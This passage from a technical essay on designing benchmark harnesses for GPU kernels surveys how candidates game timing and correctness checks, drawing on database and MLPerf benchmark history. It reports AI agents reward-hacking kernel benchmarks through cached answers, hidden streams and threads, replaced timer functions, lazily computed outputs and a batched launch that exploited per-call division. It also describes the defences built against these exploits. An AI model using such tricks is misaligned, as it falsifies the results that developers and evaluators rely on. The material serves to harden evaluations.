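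Line 9 matters as much as line 2. If the harness never checks the timed outputs, a candidate can return any array, and new inputs won't expose it. Checking the outputs is not enough if the inputs repeat. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated loop in which a language model attacks a harness whose code it can read, and a fixer patches the harness against attacks that succeed. On one kernel task, the harness checked every timed output, but a cached result still passed because all the timed calls used the same input. The eventual patch gave every warm-up and timed call a new input.

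Checking every call can add a lot of overhead for very short kernels. nataliakokoromyti's proposed fix timed each call separately, waited for the GPU between calls and checked each result in leaderboard mode. Another contributor, G-structure, ran a legitimate kernel under it and measured about 266 microseconds, compared with about 23 under lighter protections. Most of the difference came from waiting and recording events. A harness can instead check a random selection of calls, as long as the candidate cannot tell which ones. If a candidate cheats on half its calls, five random checks catch it about 97% of the time.

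Running a kernel inside a complete AI system supplies new inputs without a special generator. *RealisticTritonBench* argues that caching is unlikely to succeed there because later computations use each output immediately, over thousands of calls, while the system's state keeps changing. This is a good argument for a single run, but many of the same inputs could recur if the benchmark sends the same prompts through the system twice.

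### The cost for one large workload

The batch of 640 matrices from the eigensolver contest shows how much memory the rule can require. Each such batch takes up 640 MiB. Generating 100 of them in advance would fill 62.5 GiB, about a third of the B200's 192 gigabytes, and the harness would still need room for outputs and the solver's temporary data.

Generating the inputs one at a time requires much less memory. At any moment the harness holds one input, a saved copy for the checker and the candidate's returned eigenvectors, about 2 gigabytes in total. The patched harness for Zeng and colleagues' task has to create and release its inputs one by one, because each is about 8 GiB and 100 of them would need more than four times the B200's memory.

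Generating new inputs also takes little time. Writing 640 MiB at full bandwidth takes about 0.08 milliseconds, and making the matrices symmetric requires a few more passes over the data, so a plain random batch might take a millisecond on the GPU. Checking the three equations needs about 500 billion operations in 64-bit arithmetic, or roughly 15 milliseconds on a B200, but the contest's harness was already doing these checks after every repetition. New inputs would therefore have added perhaps a tenth of a second for this workload, in which 100 calls take an honest solver almost 11 seconds.

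Some inputs take longer to generate than others. Several of the contest's workloads use matrices with particular eigenvalues, such as evenly spaced ones. A standard way to build such a matrix is to start with a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues and multiply it on both sides by random orthogonal matrices. Generating those orthogonal matrices could take a noticeable fraction of the time needed to solve the problem. This happens outside the timed region, so it slows the evaluation without distorting the score.

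Reusing a smaller pool of inputs reduces this overhead but weakens the protection. If the harness cycles through K inputs and the candidate can store C answers, the candidate can look up the answers to a fraction C/K of the inputs once its cache is full. Twinkle's 900 MiB would have held the eigenvectors of only one large batch, but a B200 can hold those of well over 200, and the CPU's memory may hold more.

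### Storing part of the work

A candidate can also save time by storing an intermediate result. This gets around the single-use rule when part of the input stays the same.

Neural network kernels often take an input x and a set of weights, which a harness may leave unchanged while it varies x. Suppose the task is to multiply x by one weight matrix and then by another, where x has 128 rows and both weight matrices are 4,096 by 4,096. Mathematically,

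$$(xW_1)W_2 = x(W_1W_2)$$

An ordinary kernel does two matrix multiplications per call, each with about 2.1 billion multiply-and-add steps. A candidate can instead multiply the two weight matrices together during warm-up, which takes about 69 billion steps, and then do only one multiplication per timed call. This halves the timed work. It would take 32 calls to save as many steps as the preparation uses, but the harness doesn't count the preparation.

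The output is correct for every new x, so checking it doesn't detect the caching. Someone running a model with fixed weights might welcome the caching, and whether a benchmark should allow it depends on the benchmark's rules. If the rules forbid it, the harness has to treat the weights as inputs and change them for every timed call. METR varied the model weights in some of its modified KernelBench tasks to prevent cheating by caching.

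A candidate can also reuse part of the answer. If a generator builds every matrix in a workload from the same list of eigenvalues, new seeds change only the eigenvectors. The candidate could then store the eigenvalues, L, and compute only the eigenvectors, Q.

Agents also find these shortcuts in ordinary software. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes a system for speeding up code across whole repositories and includes a manual review of reward hacking by its agent. In several cases, the agent added a cache that worked because the timed workload repeated the same operation. One workload rendered the same six table objects repeatedly, so the agent stored the rendered output. In another case, the agent stored conversions of a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) into other formats. It also cached an array built from a range of numbers. Some of these caches might be sensible in a program that repeats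 the operation, but the measured speedup depends on how often the benchmark repeats it.

The repositories' own tests offered limited protection. In one case, the agent's shortcut ran only on very large inputs like those in the timed workload, so the correctness tests never triggered it. A harness that tests correctness on small inputs and speed on large ones has the same gap.

A kernel can also skip work without recognizing an input. It counts its calls, computes properly until the correctness trials are over, and then returns an old or unfinished array. Lin and colleagues run several correctness trials, which catches a kernel that stops computing after the first. But a kernel written for five trials can stop after the fifth. Checking the timed outputs catches this too, provided the inputs are new and their answers differ by more than the tolerance.

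### Reusing handles and workspaces

Honest kernels also keep state between calls. Twinkle's honest eigensolver used cuSOLVER, NVIDIA's linear algebra library. It created the library's handle, which a program needs to call the library, only once. It also kept its workspaces, the blocks of memory where the solver puts temporary values, and looked them up by batch size and matrix size.

That is a shape key, but it is harmless because the solver overwrites the workspace on each call and needs nothing already in it. A useful test is whether the candidate could have prepared the stored object from the input's shape alone, before seeing any of its values. Handles, empty workspaces and compiled code pass. Stored eigenvectors fail, and so does the product of two weight matrices if the weights count as inputs.

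*Omokage* (2026), a study of how AI agents develop GPU kernels for scientific computing, includes an audit checklist that classifies leftover state as reward hacking only when it improves speed or score. If a kernel reads an old value by mistake, returns the wrong answer and takes just as long as before, that is classified as a correctness bug. The auditor can test for caching by making two calls with different inputs.

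Information about an input's structure is harder to classify. Twinkle's honest solver examined each batch and chose a faster method when it found a pattern, such as eigenvalues clustered near 1 and −1. Suppose it had stored its choice for each batch shape and skipped the examination in later calls with that shape. Five of the contest's workloads consist of 640 matrices of 512 by 512, so if one process ran them all, the stored choice would sometimes be wrong. If each workload had its own process, the choice would be right every time, even if every call used new matrices.

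## Which reuse the rules allow

A solver that records which method suited the last batch may be cheating in one benchmark, even though the same code would be good design in another. A harness therefore needs written rules for what may persist between calls. Benchmarks for databases, processors and machine-learning systems have such rules, and several of the most important ones came out of disputes over results.

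### Benchmark specials

In the 1980s, database companies competed on DebitCredit, a simulation of bank tellers in which 95% of transactions had to finish within a second. Any company could run it and publish a number, and some dropped the requirements that slowed them down. Eight companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in August 1988, according to OraFAQ, a site for Oracle users. In a history of its first ten years, the TPC says DebitCredit did little to curb bad benchmarking.

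The council's first benchmark, TPC-A, also modeled banking. Each transaction changes the balance of one account, one teller and one branch, then adds a line to a history table. In mid-1992 Oracle announced version 7 of its database, along with far better results on TPC-A and the related TPC-B. On one VAX computer, TPC-B throughput rose from 153 to 315 transactions per second. Levine (1992), of the rival company Tandem, wrote in *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* that some of the gain probably came from a better database, but that the benchmark's implementation had also changed significantly.

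The change was an option called the discrete transaction. Oracle normally saves the old version of a row before changing it, so that it can undo the change and other users can keep reading the old data. A discrete transaction skipped this step and held its changes in memory until the end. It had many restrictions, and a hostile online post, *Re: Discreet transactions?* (1994), pointed out one of them, that it could not write to the same page of data twice. A TPC-A transaction touches each of its four tables once, so it could run as a discrete transaction.

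In 1993 the Standish Group, a consultancy, called the results seriously misleading. According to Tech Monitor, it said the integrity features left in the option were "just sufficient to execute the TPC-A benchmark test". Oracle answered, with some justification, that it had followed the specification, which did not mention benchmark specials. According to another post, *Re: Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article* (1993), several parties had searched for a violation and the one formal challenge had failed. The post also argued that benchmark specials are "in the eye of the beholder", since Rdb, a database from the computer maker DEC, also had tuning features that helped only update-heavy applications.

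The TPC responded with a new rule, Clause 0, which Tech Monitor described as an attempt to prohibit over-aggressive implementations. The version in the TPC's specification for a later benchmark, TPC-C, bans any feature whose main purpose is to improve TPC results without a corresponding use in real applications. It also supplies questions for judging a suspect feature, including these:

- Is the feature generally available, documented and supported?
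- Do its restrictions keep people from using it outside TPC benchmarks?
- Does it exploit something artificial about the benchmark, such as its limited mix of transactions?
- Does the vendor discourage customers from using it?
- Do customers in that market use it, or is there evidence that they will?

No single answer is decisive, and none of these questions is about the mechanism. In a 2007 blog post, *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating*, a former DEC engineer recalls that DEC pushed for the clause and already applied a similar test to its own work. DEC's engineers took ideas for features from TPC benchmarks, but added one only if some class of real applications could use it. The 1994 post predicted that Oracle would have to withdraw its TPC-A figures that June.

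SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, has a similar rule for processor benchmarks. A compiler optimization must help a class of programs larger than a single SPEC benchmark, and the vendor must document and support it. In February 2024, SPEC ruled that some versions of Intel's compiler broke this rule. They sped up one program in the CPU 2017 suite, an XML converter, using a transformation that SPEC found relied on advance knowledge of the program's code and data. SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results as non-compliant. The affected compilers had been in use for about two years by then.

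SPEC allows a compiler to learn from earlier runs. In its less restrictive "peak" category, a vendor can run each program on a training input, record which branches it takes, and recompile using that record. The timed run uses a different input, so only knowledge about the program carries over, and a software company could also collect that knowledge before shipping its product.

### Precomputed answers in TPC-D

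The TPC's next big dispute was closer to the caching kernels of the previous section. TPC-D, first released in May 1995 (TPC, 1998), measured how fast a database answers 17 business questions about a large set of orders and handles two kinds of update. By the late 1990s, databases could store a query's result as a table, called a materialized view, and keep it up to date as the data changed. Since everyone knew the 17 questions, a vendor could build views for them before timing began.

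The benchmark varied the details of each question, but this was weak protection, since new inputs don't help much if the candidate can prepare for all of them. One question, for example, asks for sales revenue in a randomly chosen region and year. With five regions and five years, it has only 25 versions, and one small view can hold the answers to all of them.

The scoring made the effect dramatic. TPC-D's main single-user metric used the geometric mean of the 19 times. If a view makes one query 1,000 times as fast, the score rises by a factor of

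$$1000^{1/19} \approx 1.44$$

and if views do the same for all 17 queries, the score rises about 480-fold, even though the updates are no faster. In practice the updates get slower, because the database has to maintain the views, and that cost does count.

Precomputed views make sense for a bank that prints the same sales report every morning, but an analyst who thinks of a new question can't have one ready. So in 1999 the TPC replaced TPC-D with two benchmarks that used nearly the same queries. TPC-R, which was based on TPC-D version 2 (TPC, 2002), represented regular reporting and allowed precomputed views. TPC-H represents ad hoc questions and prohibits them. It also restricts indexes to primary keys, foreign keys and dates, the columns that a designer would index without having seen the queries. The scoring formula counts each query as taking at least a thousandth of the slowest query's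 time, so one near-zero time can't dominate the mean.

TPC-R is now obsolete and TPC-H is still in use, which suggests that vendors and buyers were less interested in comparing systems on stored answers. The council only had to specify which users each benchmark represented, so it never had to decide whether using a materialized view is cheating in general.

### Cold runs, hot runs and ClickBench

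ClickBench, a benchmark from the database company ClickHouse, runs 43 queries on a table of about 100 million rows of web traffic data. It runs each query three times in a row. The first run's time is the cold result, which includes reading data from disk, and the faster of the other two is the hot result.

This is the repeated-input design that let the cached eigensolver win, and ClickBench relies on a rule to make it safe. Testers must turn off any cache of query results. They may keep a cache of the source data, though they should flush it before the first run if they can. They must also turn off any cache of intermediate data that sits near the end of the query's execution, because it works much like a result cache.

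The distinction depends on which stage of the query a stored object comes from, since reusing one from a later stage leaves less of the query to measure. If the data is already in memory, the database doesn't have to read it from disk, but it still has to filter, group and sort 100 million rows.

GPU kernels can also be timed cold or hot, depending on whether the harness clears the L2 cache. In a neural network, a kernel often reads data that the previous kernel has just written, and some of that data is still in the cache, so a cold time would be too pessimistic. A harness can report both times, as ClickBench does, if it labels them.

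### State that must survive

Contracts can also require state to persist. A bank can't forget a deposit because the power failed. Saving every transaction to disk is slow, however, so a database that kept everything in memory would get a better score. The TPC's specification for TPC-C therefore requires confirmed transactions to survive a crash, a loss of memory contents and the failure of a disk. The test works like this:

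1. The tester counts the orders in the database.
2. The system runs the workload, and a separate file records each order that the system confirms.
3. The tester causes a failure, for example by cutting the power.
4. The system restarts and recovers.
5. The tester looks for every confirmed order in the database and counts the orders again.

Some GPU kernels have similar requirements. During training, a kernel for batch normalization (which rescales data using its average and spread) returns an output and also updates running averages that the model uses later. A candidate that skips the update saves a little time. A harness that compares only the returned output will pass it, so the contract must list every array the call should change, and the harness must check them all.

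The TPC backs its rules with disclosure and an independent audit. TPC-C's specification devotes a clause to each, and the audit clause includes the auditor's checklist. Silicon Graphics' *TPC Benchmark A Full Disclosure* (1994) shows how much an entrant had to reveal. It reports 2,049.71 transactions per second from a system costing $11,137,661, or $5,433.77 per transaction per second, and itemizes the price down to a $380 development license. It also names the auditing firm, Performance Metrics of Los Gatos, California, so a competitor who doubted the result could identify both the system's components and its auditor.

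### What MLPerf bans

MLPerf Inference, from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems run trained AI models. Its harness is a program called LoadGen, which sends queries to the system and times the replies. The version 0.5 rules (MLPerf, 2019) ban caching queries, responses or intermediate results. They also ban merging identical queries so that one computation answers several.

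The ban is necessary because LoadGen samples at random from a library with replacement, so the same image can come up many times. One scenario requires 270,336 queries for image models. If the library held 1,024 images, each would appear about 264 times, and a system that stored its answers could avoid more than 99% of the work. The accuracy run wouldn't expose this shortcut, since that run uses each sample exactly once.

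Entrants may rearrange a model's weights in memory, combine operations, choose a different number format for each operation and drop code whose results nobody uses. They may also do some processing of the inputs before timing starts, such as resizing images or padding them to any size, though here the rules include the warning "don't be creative".

Entrants may convert weights to a smaller number format, but the description of the method must be "much much smaller" than the weights it produces. Otherwise, an entrant could hide a large table of stored information in the method. The rules also prohibit techniques that help in an experiment of fixed length but would not apply to a long-running service, except in the offline scenario, where the system gets all its work at once.

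### Three compliance tests

*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes tests that check for violations by changing something that shouldn't affect a system that follows the rules.

The caching test compares repeated samples with unique ones:

1. LoadGen runs the workload with a different sample in every query and records the speed.
2. It runs the workload again, repeating samples.
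3. A script compares the two speeds. A system that stores answers will be much faster in the second run.

The comparison must allow a small difference in speed, because ordinary hardware caches also make repeated data a little faster to process. A larger problem is that the test misses a system that already stores the answers to the whole library, since both runs are then equally fast. To catch this, MLPerf can replace the standard data set with a custom one for which the system has no stored answers.

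The caching test doesn't suit every model. An MLPerf list of required tests includes it for the image-related models ResNet-50, Stable Diffusion XL and PointPainting, but not for the language model BERT. This is probably because sentences vary in length, so repeating a short one would be faster even without a cache.

The seed test looks for systems tuned to one particular sequence of queries:

1. The official seed fixes the sequence. The 2019 rules publish it a week before the submission deadline, so that everyone gets the same work.
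2. LoadGen runs the workload with that seed.
3. It runs the workload again with other seeds.
4. A large drop in speed suggests that the system was relying on the official sequence.

The seed test would catch a system that had planned its work around a known burst of queries. It wouldn't catch one that recognizes images by their contents, because every seed draws from the same library. The later list of required tests omits the seed test.

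The third test checks accuracy during timed runs. LoadGen normally discards the answers from these runs because storing them would add overhead. A system could therefore give less accurate answers in the timed run than in the accuracy run. Line 7 of the ten-line sketch has the same gap.

1. LoadGen makes an accuracy run and saves every answer.
2. It makes a timed run and saves a random selection of answers.
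3. A script checks the selection against the saved answers from the accuracy run.

TEST06, one of the new tests needed for language models, checks that the first token (word fragment) a system reports for timing matches the first token in its final answer. It also checks that the answer doesn't end in a string of end-of-text markers, which would otherwise count as output and raise the number of tokens per second.

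A benchmark that MLCommons (2026) built around the open model GPT-OSS 120B uses different data for speed and accuracy. The timed task is to summarize medical articles with little reasoning, while the accuracy task is to answer hard questions in mathematics, science and programming. Answers from the two runs therefore can't be compared, so MLCommons added two tests. TEST07 runs the science questions in the system's timed mode and checks the accuracy. TEST09 requires the average length of the summaries to be within 10% of the reference average of 1,250 tokens.

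Together these stop a system from switching to a cheaper model during timed runs or cutting its summaries short. But a system can easily tell a science question from a 5,000-token medical article, so it could still answer the questions carefully and write poor summaries of the right length. MLPerf's rules forbid systems to detect the benchmark and behave differently, and that rule seems to be the safeguard in this case.

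The tests also rely on entrants to run them in good faith. The entrant puts a file called `audit.config` in the working directory, runs the benchmark as usual, and then runs a checking script. Any program can detect a test by looking for that file. A company would have trouble explaining code that did this, but an optimizing agent might add it simply because versions that included it scored better.

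### Would the saving survive in the declared use?

Clause 0, the split of TPC-D, and MLPerf's ban on tricks for fixed-length experiments all suggest that reuse is legitimate if the time it saves in the benchmark would also be saved in the use that the benchmark is supposed to represent.

This can be put as a calculation. Suppose a candidate spends P on preparation that serves n calls. Each call then takes a time c to look for a stored result, and a fraction h of the calls find one. The rest also need the full computation, which takes T. The average time per call is

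$$t = \frac{P}{n} + c + (1-h)\,T$$

This number will be too small if a benchmark leaves out P, implies a larger n than users would have, or gives a higher h. The contract should set all three to match the declared use.

Suppose a function caches its results in a service where some requests repeat. Every call does a lookup that takes 0.5 milliseconds, and a new input also needs a computation that takes 20. If 99% of the benchmark's calls repeat an earlier input, the average is 0.7 milliseconds. If only 30% of real requests are repeats, the real average is 14.5. The cache is a sensible optimization that makes the service about 1.4 times as fast, but the benchmark would show a speedup of nearly 29 times. Banning the cache would give 20 milliseconds, which is also wrong for this service but much closer to the real average. The best test replays requests in the same pattern as real traffic.

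| Stored state | The saving survives if | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared query plan | The application sends the same query with different values | Vary the values, including unusual ones |
| Index | Users read the table often between changes | Include updates in the timed run |
| Settings found by autotuning | Each input shape recurs many times | Report the tuning time and limit it |
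| Packed weights | The model's weights stay fixed | Change the weights only if users would |
| Saved results | Real requests repeat | Match the real rate of repeats |

Reusing a query plan can be risky even though the plan contains no answers. Before running a query, a database plans which tables to read first and which indexes to use, and it can keep this plan for later. A plan chosen for a rare value may be very slow for a common one. A benchmark that always queries the same customer would measure the time saved by reusing the plan but miss this slowdown.

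The value of n matters most for autotuning. An autotuner tries several versions of a kernel during the warm-up call and keeps the fastest. With 20 versions at 125 milliseconds each (the default in Triton's `do_bench`), tuning takes 2.5 seconds. If the best version saves 0.1 milliseconds per call, recovering that time takes 25,000 calls with the same shape. A language model serving millions of requests reaches that number quickly, but a researcher who tries a new shape every few minutes may never reach it. A benchmark that doesn't time the warm-up reports the same figure for both.

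Packing weights means rearranging them into the order in which the hardware reads them fastest. A model in service has fixed weights that can be packed once, and one second of packing spread over a million calls adds a microsecond to each. In training, the weights change at every step, so the packing must be repeated and belongs inside the timed region. For the same reason, a candidate may multiply two weight matrices together in advance in a benchmark of serving a fixed model, but doing so in a training benchmark is cheating.

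The formula leaves out memory. A kernel benchmark usually gives the candidate an entire GPU, so the candidate can keep a cache of several gigabytes without penalty. In production, that memory would otherwise hold the model or other users' data. A contract can cap the memory that a candidate may keep between calls.

Benchmarks of AI services now apply something close to this criterion. A language model computes intermediate values for each token in a prompt, and prefix caching lets it reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same tokens. InferenceX, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis, turns prefix caching off for tests on random text, where SemiAnalysis says that unrelated requests should not get "artificial cache hits". Prefix caching stays on in its AgentX tests, which replay sessions with AI agents. Each request in such a session repeats most of the previous one, and SemiAnalysis'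 *Prefix caching* calls reuse the defining property of that workload. AgentX publishes the hit rate beside each result.

Publishing h is a good habit because readers whose requests repeat less often can adjust the figure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* takes a similar approach, replaying real coding sessions with realistic optimizations turned on. Some hits would still be artificial, such as those left over from an earlier run of the same recorded sessions. NVIDIA's *InferenceX AgentX MVP Benchmark*, a guide to running AgentX with the company's own tool, describes a scenario with locked rules, a warm-up, and cache-busting, which is a general term for altering inputs so that old entries no longer match.

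The weakness of this criterion is that somebody has to declare the use. If entrants declare it after seeing their results, they can justify almost any cache. Many kernel benchmarks declare little beyond a shape and a reference implementation, so it is unclear whether the weights count as fixed. The benchmark's owner should settle this before the first submission.

### Rules that a search can feel

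Human institutions can enforce a vague rule. MLPerf's review process lets named companies object to each other's results and settle the details between themselves. A committee can exclude a deceptive entry, and MLPerf's submission rules let it waive a problem that changes performance by less than 2% if the entrant promises to fix it next time. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) lets auditors examine anything they find suspicious. This works because the companies will compete again in the next round and care about their reputations.

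According to the 2019 MLPerf rules, about one run in 100 will be slightly better by luck, so a company could improve its result by repeating the benchmark and picking the best run. The rules discourage this as "very naughty". An evolutionary search that keeps the top score out of a thousand does this by design.

Auditors also can't keep up with a search. At one hour each, auditing the 182,798 submissions that KernelBot received in about a month would take one person about 88 years of full-time work. Auditing only the winners is feasible and worth doing, but by then the search may have built thousands of later versions on an exploit. SPEC's sanction came about two years after the compilers it concerned, whereas an optimizing agent responds to the score it gets in the next few seconds. Telling the agent not to cheat may make little difference, as METR found with o3.

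Rules have the advantage over mechanisms that they can depend on judgments no script can make, such as whether customers would use discrete transactions. A mechanism can only enforce a distinction that somebody has already made precise, and the declared use makes it precise. MLPerf's compliance scripts are a step toward such enforcement. The MLCommons documentation describes a single option that turns on the compliance runs, so a harness could run them automatically for every submission instead of once per round.

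*CANN Bench* writes defences into its specification from the start. Its contract bans storing outputs, tampering with the clock, moving the work to the CPU, returning objects that postpone the computation, and handing the task to an existing library. The evaluator enforces much of this while the candidate runs. For example, it accepts only genuine PyTorch tensors as outputs, which rules out tensor-like wrappers that compute nothing until they are read. Each operator has 20 public test cases and 80 hidden ones, so a table of answers to the public cases is of little use on the leaderboard.

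The harness does less to enforce the ban on storing outputs. The optional trial with new inputs also adds 0.01 to every floating-point value, so the inputs differ even if the candidate has reset the random seed, but the default leaderboard run skips this trial. The harness starts a new process for each operator, which prevents a candidate from reusing one operator's results for the next, but apparently not in later calls to the same operator. The contract forbids replaying an answer in those calls, but a search guided only by its score would still learn to do it.

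The benchmark has stricter rules where its checks are unreliable. It restricts candidates that use several streams, because its tools can't yet observe every stream reliably, and it sends opaque precompiled code to a human reviewer. Refusing to rank kernels that the harness can't check penalizes some legitimate ones, but it also keeps the search from improving its score by exploiting those gaps.

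A better arrangement is to make the rule part of the interface, so that breaking it brings no reward. For the task with two weight matrices, the contract might look like this:

```
declared use:      one trained model answering many requests
prepare(W1, W2):   untimed, at most 10 seconds and 1 GB of storage
run(x):            timed, with a new x in every call
may persist:       whatever prepare() stores, handles, empty workspaces
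may not persist:   anything computed from x
score is zero if:  any checked output is wrong
```

The harness calls `prepare` before any `x` exists, so the candidate can combine or pack the weights but can't store answers. `run` can still save what it computes from `x`, but each call gets a new `x`, so the agent gains nothing by doing this. To benchmark training instead, the harness would change the weights before every call and move `prepare` inside the timed region.

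Even under this contract, a candidate can still learn and remember something that all the inputs have in common, such as the solver that suits every matrix of a certain size. If real users send matrices with that regularity, the saving is genuine. Otherwise, the harness should mix different kinds of matrix of the same size within one process, in roughly the proportions users would send.

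## Work hidden from the clock

Even if a contract specifies which work belongs in the timed region, the clock may not record all of it. In the ten-line sketch, the measured time is the interval between two markers in one GPU queue. A candidate can reduce the measured time without computing any faster, for example by running work in another queue, finishing it after the second marker, or changing the function that reads the markers.

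### A second stream

Suppose a kernel takes 2 milliseconds, and the Python function that launches it uses a stream of its own.

1. The harness puts the `start` marker in the main stream.
2. The candidate puts its kernel in a second stream and returns an output array that the kernel has not yet filled.
3. The harness puts the `stop` marker in the main stream. Nothing is ahead of it, so the GPU stamps it a few microseconds after `start`.
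4. The harness waits for the whole GPU to finish, including the second stream.
5. The harness subtracts one stamp from the other and gets a few microseconds. The array now holds the right answer, so the correctness check passes.

The wait in step 4 does cover the hidden kernel, but it comes after both stamps and can't change them.

Li and colleagues found this flaw in KernelBench's timing code while training CUDA-L1. In their initial version, 82 of 250 generated kernels (32.8%) exploited it, which produced an apparent overall speedup of 18×. The published system, trained with this and several other loopholes closed, averages 3.12× with a median of 1.42×. Their fix changes the timing code along these lines:

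```
1  start.record(main)
2  output = candidate(x)
3  for s in candidate_streams:
4      main.wait_for(s)
5  stop.record(main)
6  synchronize()
```

Lines 3 and 4 make the main stream, and therefore the `stop` marker, wait until the candidate's other streams have finished. This works only if the harness has a complete list of those streams, and compiled code can create streams that PyTorch doesn't track. If the list might be incomplete, the harness can make the CPU wait for all GPU work to finish before recording `stop`. That adds a CPU-GPU round trip to every measurement, which hardly matters for a 2-millisecond kernel but badly distorts the time of a 5-microsecond one.

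Lin and colleagues found hidden streams in 100 submissions to SOL-ExecBench, or 2.5% of the total. This rate is much lower than in CUDA-L1, possibly because their harness rejected the submissions it caught, whereas CUDA-L1's model was training on the false times. They added extra waits and banned the use of multiple streams. They accept that the ban handicaps some honest candidates, which may be unable to match a baseline built with PyTorch's compiler, but argue that large language-model kernels seldom gain much from extra streams.

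### Threads, forks and empty graphs

Waiting for the GPU covers only work already in a queue. A candidate can start a background thread, return at once and let the thread launch the kernel a millisecond later. If the harness waits for the GPU before then, the GPU is idle and the wait ends immediately. The output only has to be ready when the harness compares it with the reference, and the thread may have plenty of time to finish if the harness first copies arrays or runs the reference.

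Agents on SOL-ExecBench tried to hide work from the clock with Python threads and with `torch.jit.fork`, a PyTorch function that can run a task in the background and return a placeholder for the result. The harness counts active threads and uses a language model to check the code for forks. The thread count should come from the operating system, because Python's own count omits threads started by compiled code. The harness should also take its first count before it loads the candidate. Otherwise, a thread that starts during loading appears in both counts and is missed.

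Another case resembles a hidden stream but relies on a CUDA graph, which is a recording of GPU work that a program can replay with a single launch. PyTorch makes the recording on a separate stream, and one candidate did not launch its kernel on that stream. The kernel therefore ran during the recording and filled the output array, but the recording stayed empty. The array passed the correctness check, and every timed replay launched nothing. Lin and colleagues call this exploit particularly sophisticated, though a programmer could easily do the same by accident.

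Better timing can't fix this, because there was no work to time. Before the timed run, the harness has to fill the array with NaN or change the input so that the old answer is wrong, and then check the output of that run.

### Outputs that compute when read

A candidate can return an object that looks like an array but contains only the instructions for computing one. For a matrix multiplication, the object stores the two input matrices and reports the correct output shape. The multiplication runs only when the comparison function reads the values, after the clock has stopped. Li and colleagues credit GitHub users with discovering this exploit.

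Their defence checks that the output is a tensor (PyTorch's array type), has the type name `Tensor` or `Parameter`, is on the right device, has memory allocated and has a valid memory address. The name check is weak because a candidate can define its own class and call it `Tensor`. Python's usual type test, `isinstance`, is no better, because it accepts any class derived from the real one. SOL-ExecBench avoids both weaknesses by accepting only PyTorch's own tensor class, as *CANN Bench* does.

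The harness can avoid the problem by creating the output array itself and passing it to the candidate to fill. It then reads its own array and ignores any object the candidate returns. The same arrangement made NaN filling reliable.

### Replaced clocks

Python looks up functions by name while a program runs, so code in the same process can put a different function under an existing name. Programmers call this monkey patching and often use it in tests. A candidate could use it to replace `elapsed_time`, which subtracts one timestamp from the other, with a version that returns a hundredth of the true value.

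Lin and colleagues found monkey patching of this sort in 134 submissions (3.3%), and Baslak and colleagues report timer manipulation in GPU MODE's live competitions. SOL-ExecBench records the memory addresses of critical functions before the candidate runs and compares them afterwards. This catches a simple replacement, but it can miss a candidate that changes the instructions inside a Python function, since the function's address stays the same. It can also miss a replacement that returns one false time and then restores the original function. *CANN Bench* rejects runs whose timing or profiling functions can no longer be trusted, but its criteria for rejection are unpublished.

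PyGPUBench instead moves the timing loop out of Python and into compiled C++, where replacing a Python function does not affect the clock. The candidate still shares an address space with the loop, so it could in principle find and alter the loop's data. PyGPUBench's developers think a language model is unlikely to write a compiled extension that does this, but that may be optimistic. Some SOL-ExecBench submissions already contained precompiled machine code, disguised as text and loaded at run time. They did this to evade source-code review rather than to attack a compiled timer, but both tasks require some of the same skills.

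### Fifteen calls in one launch

In early 2026, a submission to a GPU MODE contest got a false time without moving any work outside the timed region. The task was grouped matrix multiplication in NVFP4, in which each call multiplies several independent pairs of matrices. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell NVFP4 Hackathon Terms and Conditions*, this round ran from January 17 to February 13. Each call took only tens of microseconds, so the harness timed 15 calls together and divided the total by 15.

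nataliakokoromyti explained how an AI agent's submission took advantage of the division:

1. During the first 15 calls, it computed each answer normally and remembered the input objects and the arrays that held their results.
2. It built tables that let a single launch handle all 15 problems. With eight pairs of matrices in each problem, that meant 120 multiplications.
3. In later rounds, the first call launched this combined kernel.
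4. The other 14 calls looked up their result arrays and launched nothing.

GPU MODE (2026) measured the effect on the contest's four test cases. Times are in microseconds, and K is the number of products the kernel sums for each output entry.

| Case | K | One honest call | Combined launch | Combined launch ÷ 15 | False gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,168 | 55.07 | not used | not used | none |
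| 2 | 2,048 | 39.23 | 345.98 | 23.07 | 1.70× |
| 3 | 4,096 | 21.34 | 126.98 | 8.47 | 2.52× |
| 4 | 1,536 | 18.75 | 72.51 | 4.83 | 3.88× |

In the fourth case, the combined launch took 72.51 microseconds. Dividing by 15 gave 4.83 microseconds per call, compared with 18.75 for an honest call, a false gain of 3.88×. The gains across all four cases have a geometric mean of about 2, so the exploit roughly halved the submission's overall time.

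The combined launch did all 15 computations within the timed period. It saved time mainly by starting up once instead of 15 times. When GPU MODE profiled the kernel, one tile (a block of work) took 19.55 microseconds and 148 tiles took 24.26, so startup accounted for about 80% of the larger run. Combining calls also kept more of the chip busy, since a normal call in the fourth case used only 128 of the GPU's 148 processors.

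The submission switched the exploit off when K was above 4,096, which is why the first case shows no gain. When GPU MODE forced it on, the combined launch took 770.43 microseconds, or about 51 per call, only 8% faster than a call without the exploit. The agent had presumably tested where combining calls was worthwhile.

A program with 15 independent problems ready at once could save real time by using this kernel. But the contest was meant to score one call, and in a neural network a layer's input usually doesn't exist until the previous layer has finished.

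### Two proposed repairs

Cloning the inputs did not stop the submission, because it could match them to the earlier ones by shape. But it had to collect all 15 inputs before it could launch, so it returned some output arrays before they held an answer and filled them later. The contest's checker made this easier because an indentation error caused it to examine only the last of the 15 outputs.

nataliakokoromyti's repair, which waits for the GPU and checks the output after every call, also fixed that error. An array that the candidate planned to fill later would then fail. The expected cost was about 5 microseconds per wait, but in G-structure's test of an honest kernel the measured time rose by about 1,040%, from 23 microseconds to 266.

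The waits themselves probably account for only part of such a large increase. When calls follow each other without a pause, the CPU can prepare the next launch while the GPU is still busy. After a full wait, the GPU is idle while the CPU prepares the next launch, so the time between `start` and `stop` also includes that preparation.

The extra time also makes fast and slow kernels score alike. If the harness adds 243 microseconds to every run, kernels that take 10 and 20 microseconds are timed at 253 and 263, and a twofold difference shrinks to 4%. G-structure worried that the leaderboard would rank kernels by how little the harness slowed them down.

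G-structure's alternative was to fingerprint the outputs. After a call returns, the harness picks random positions in the output array and computes a weighted sum of the values there:

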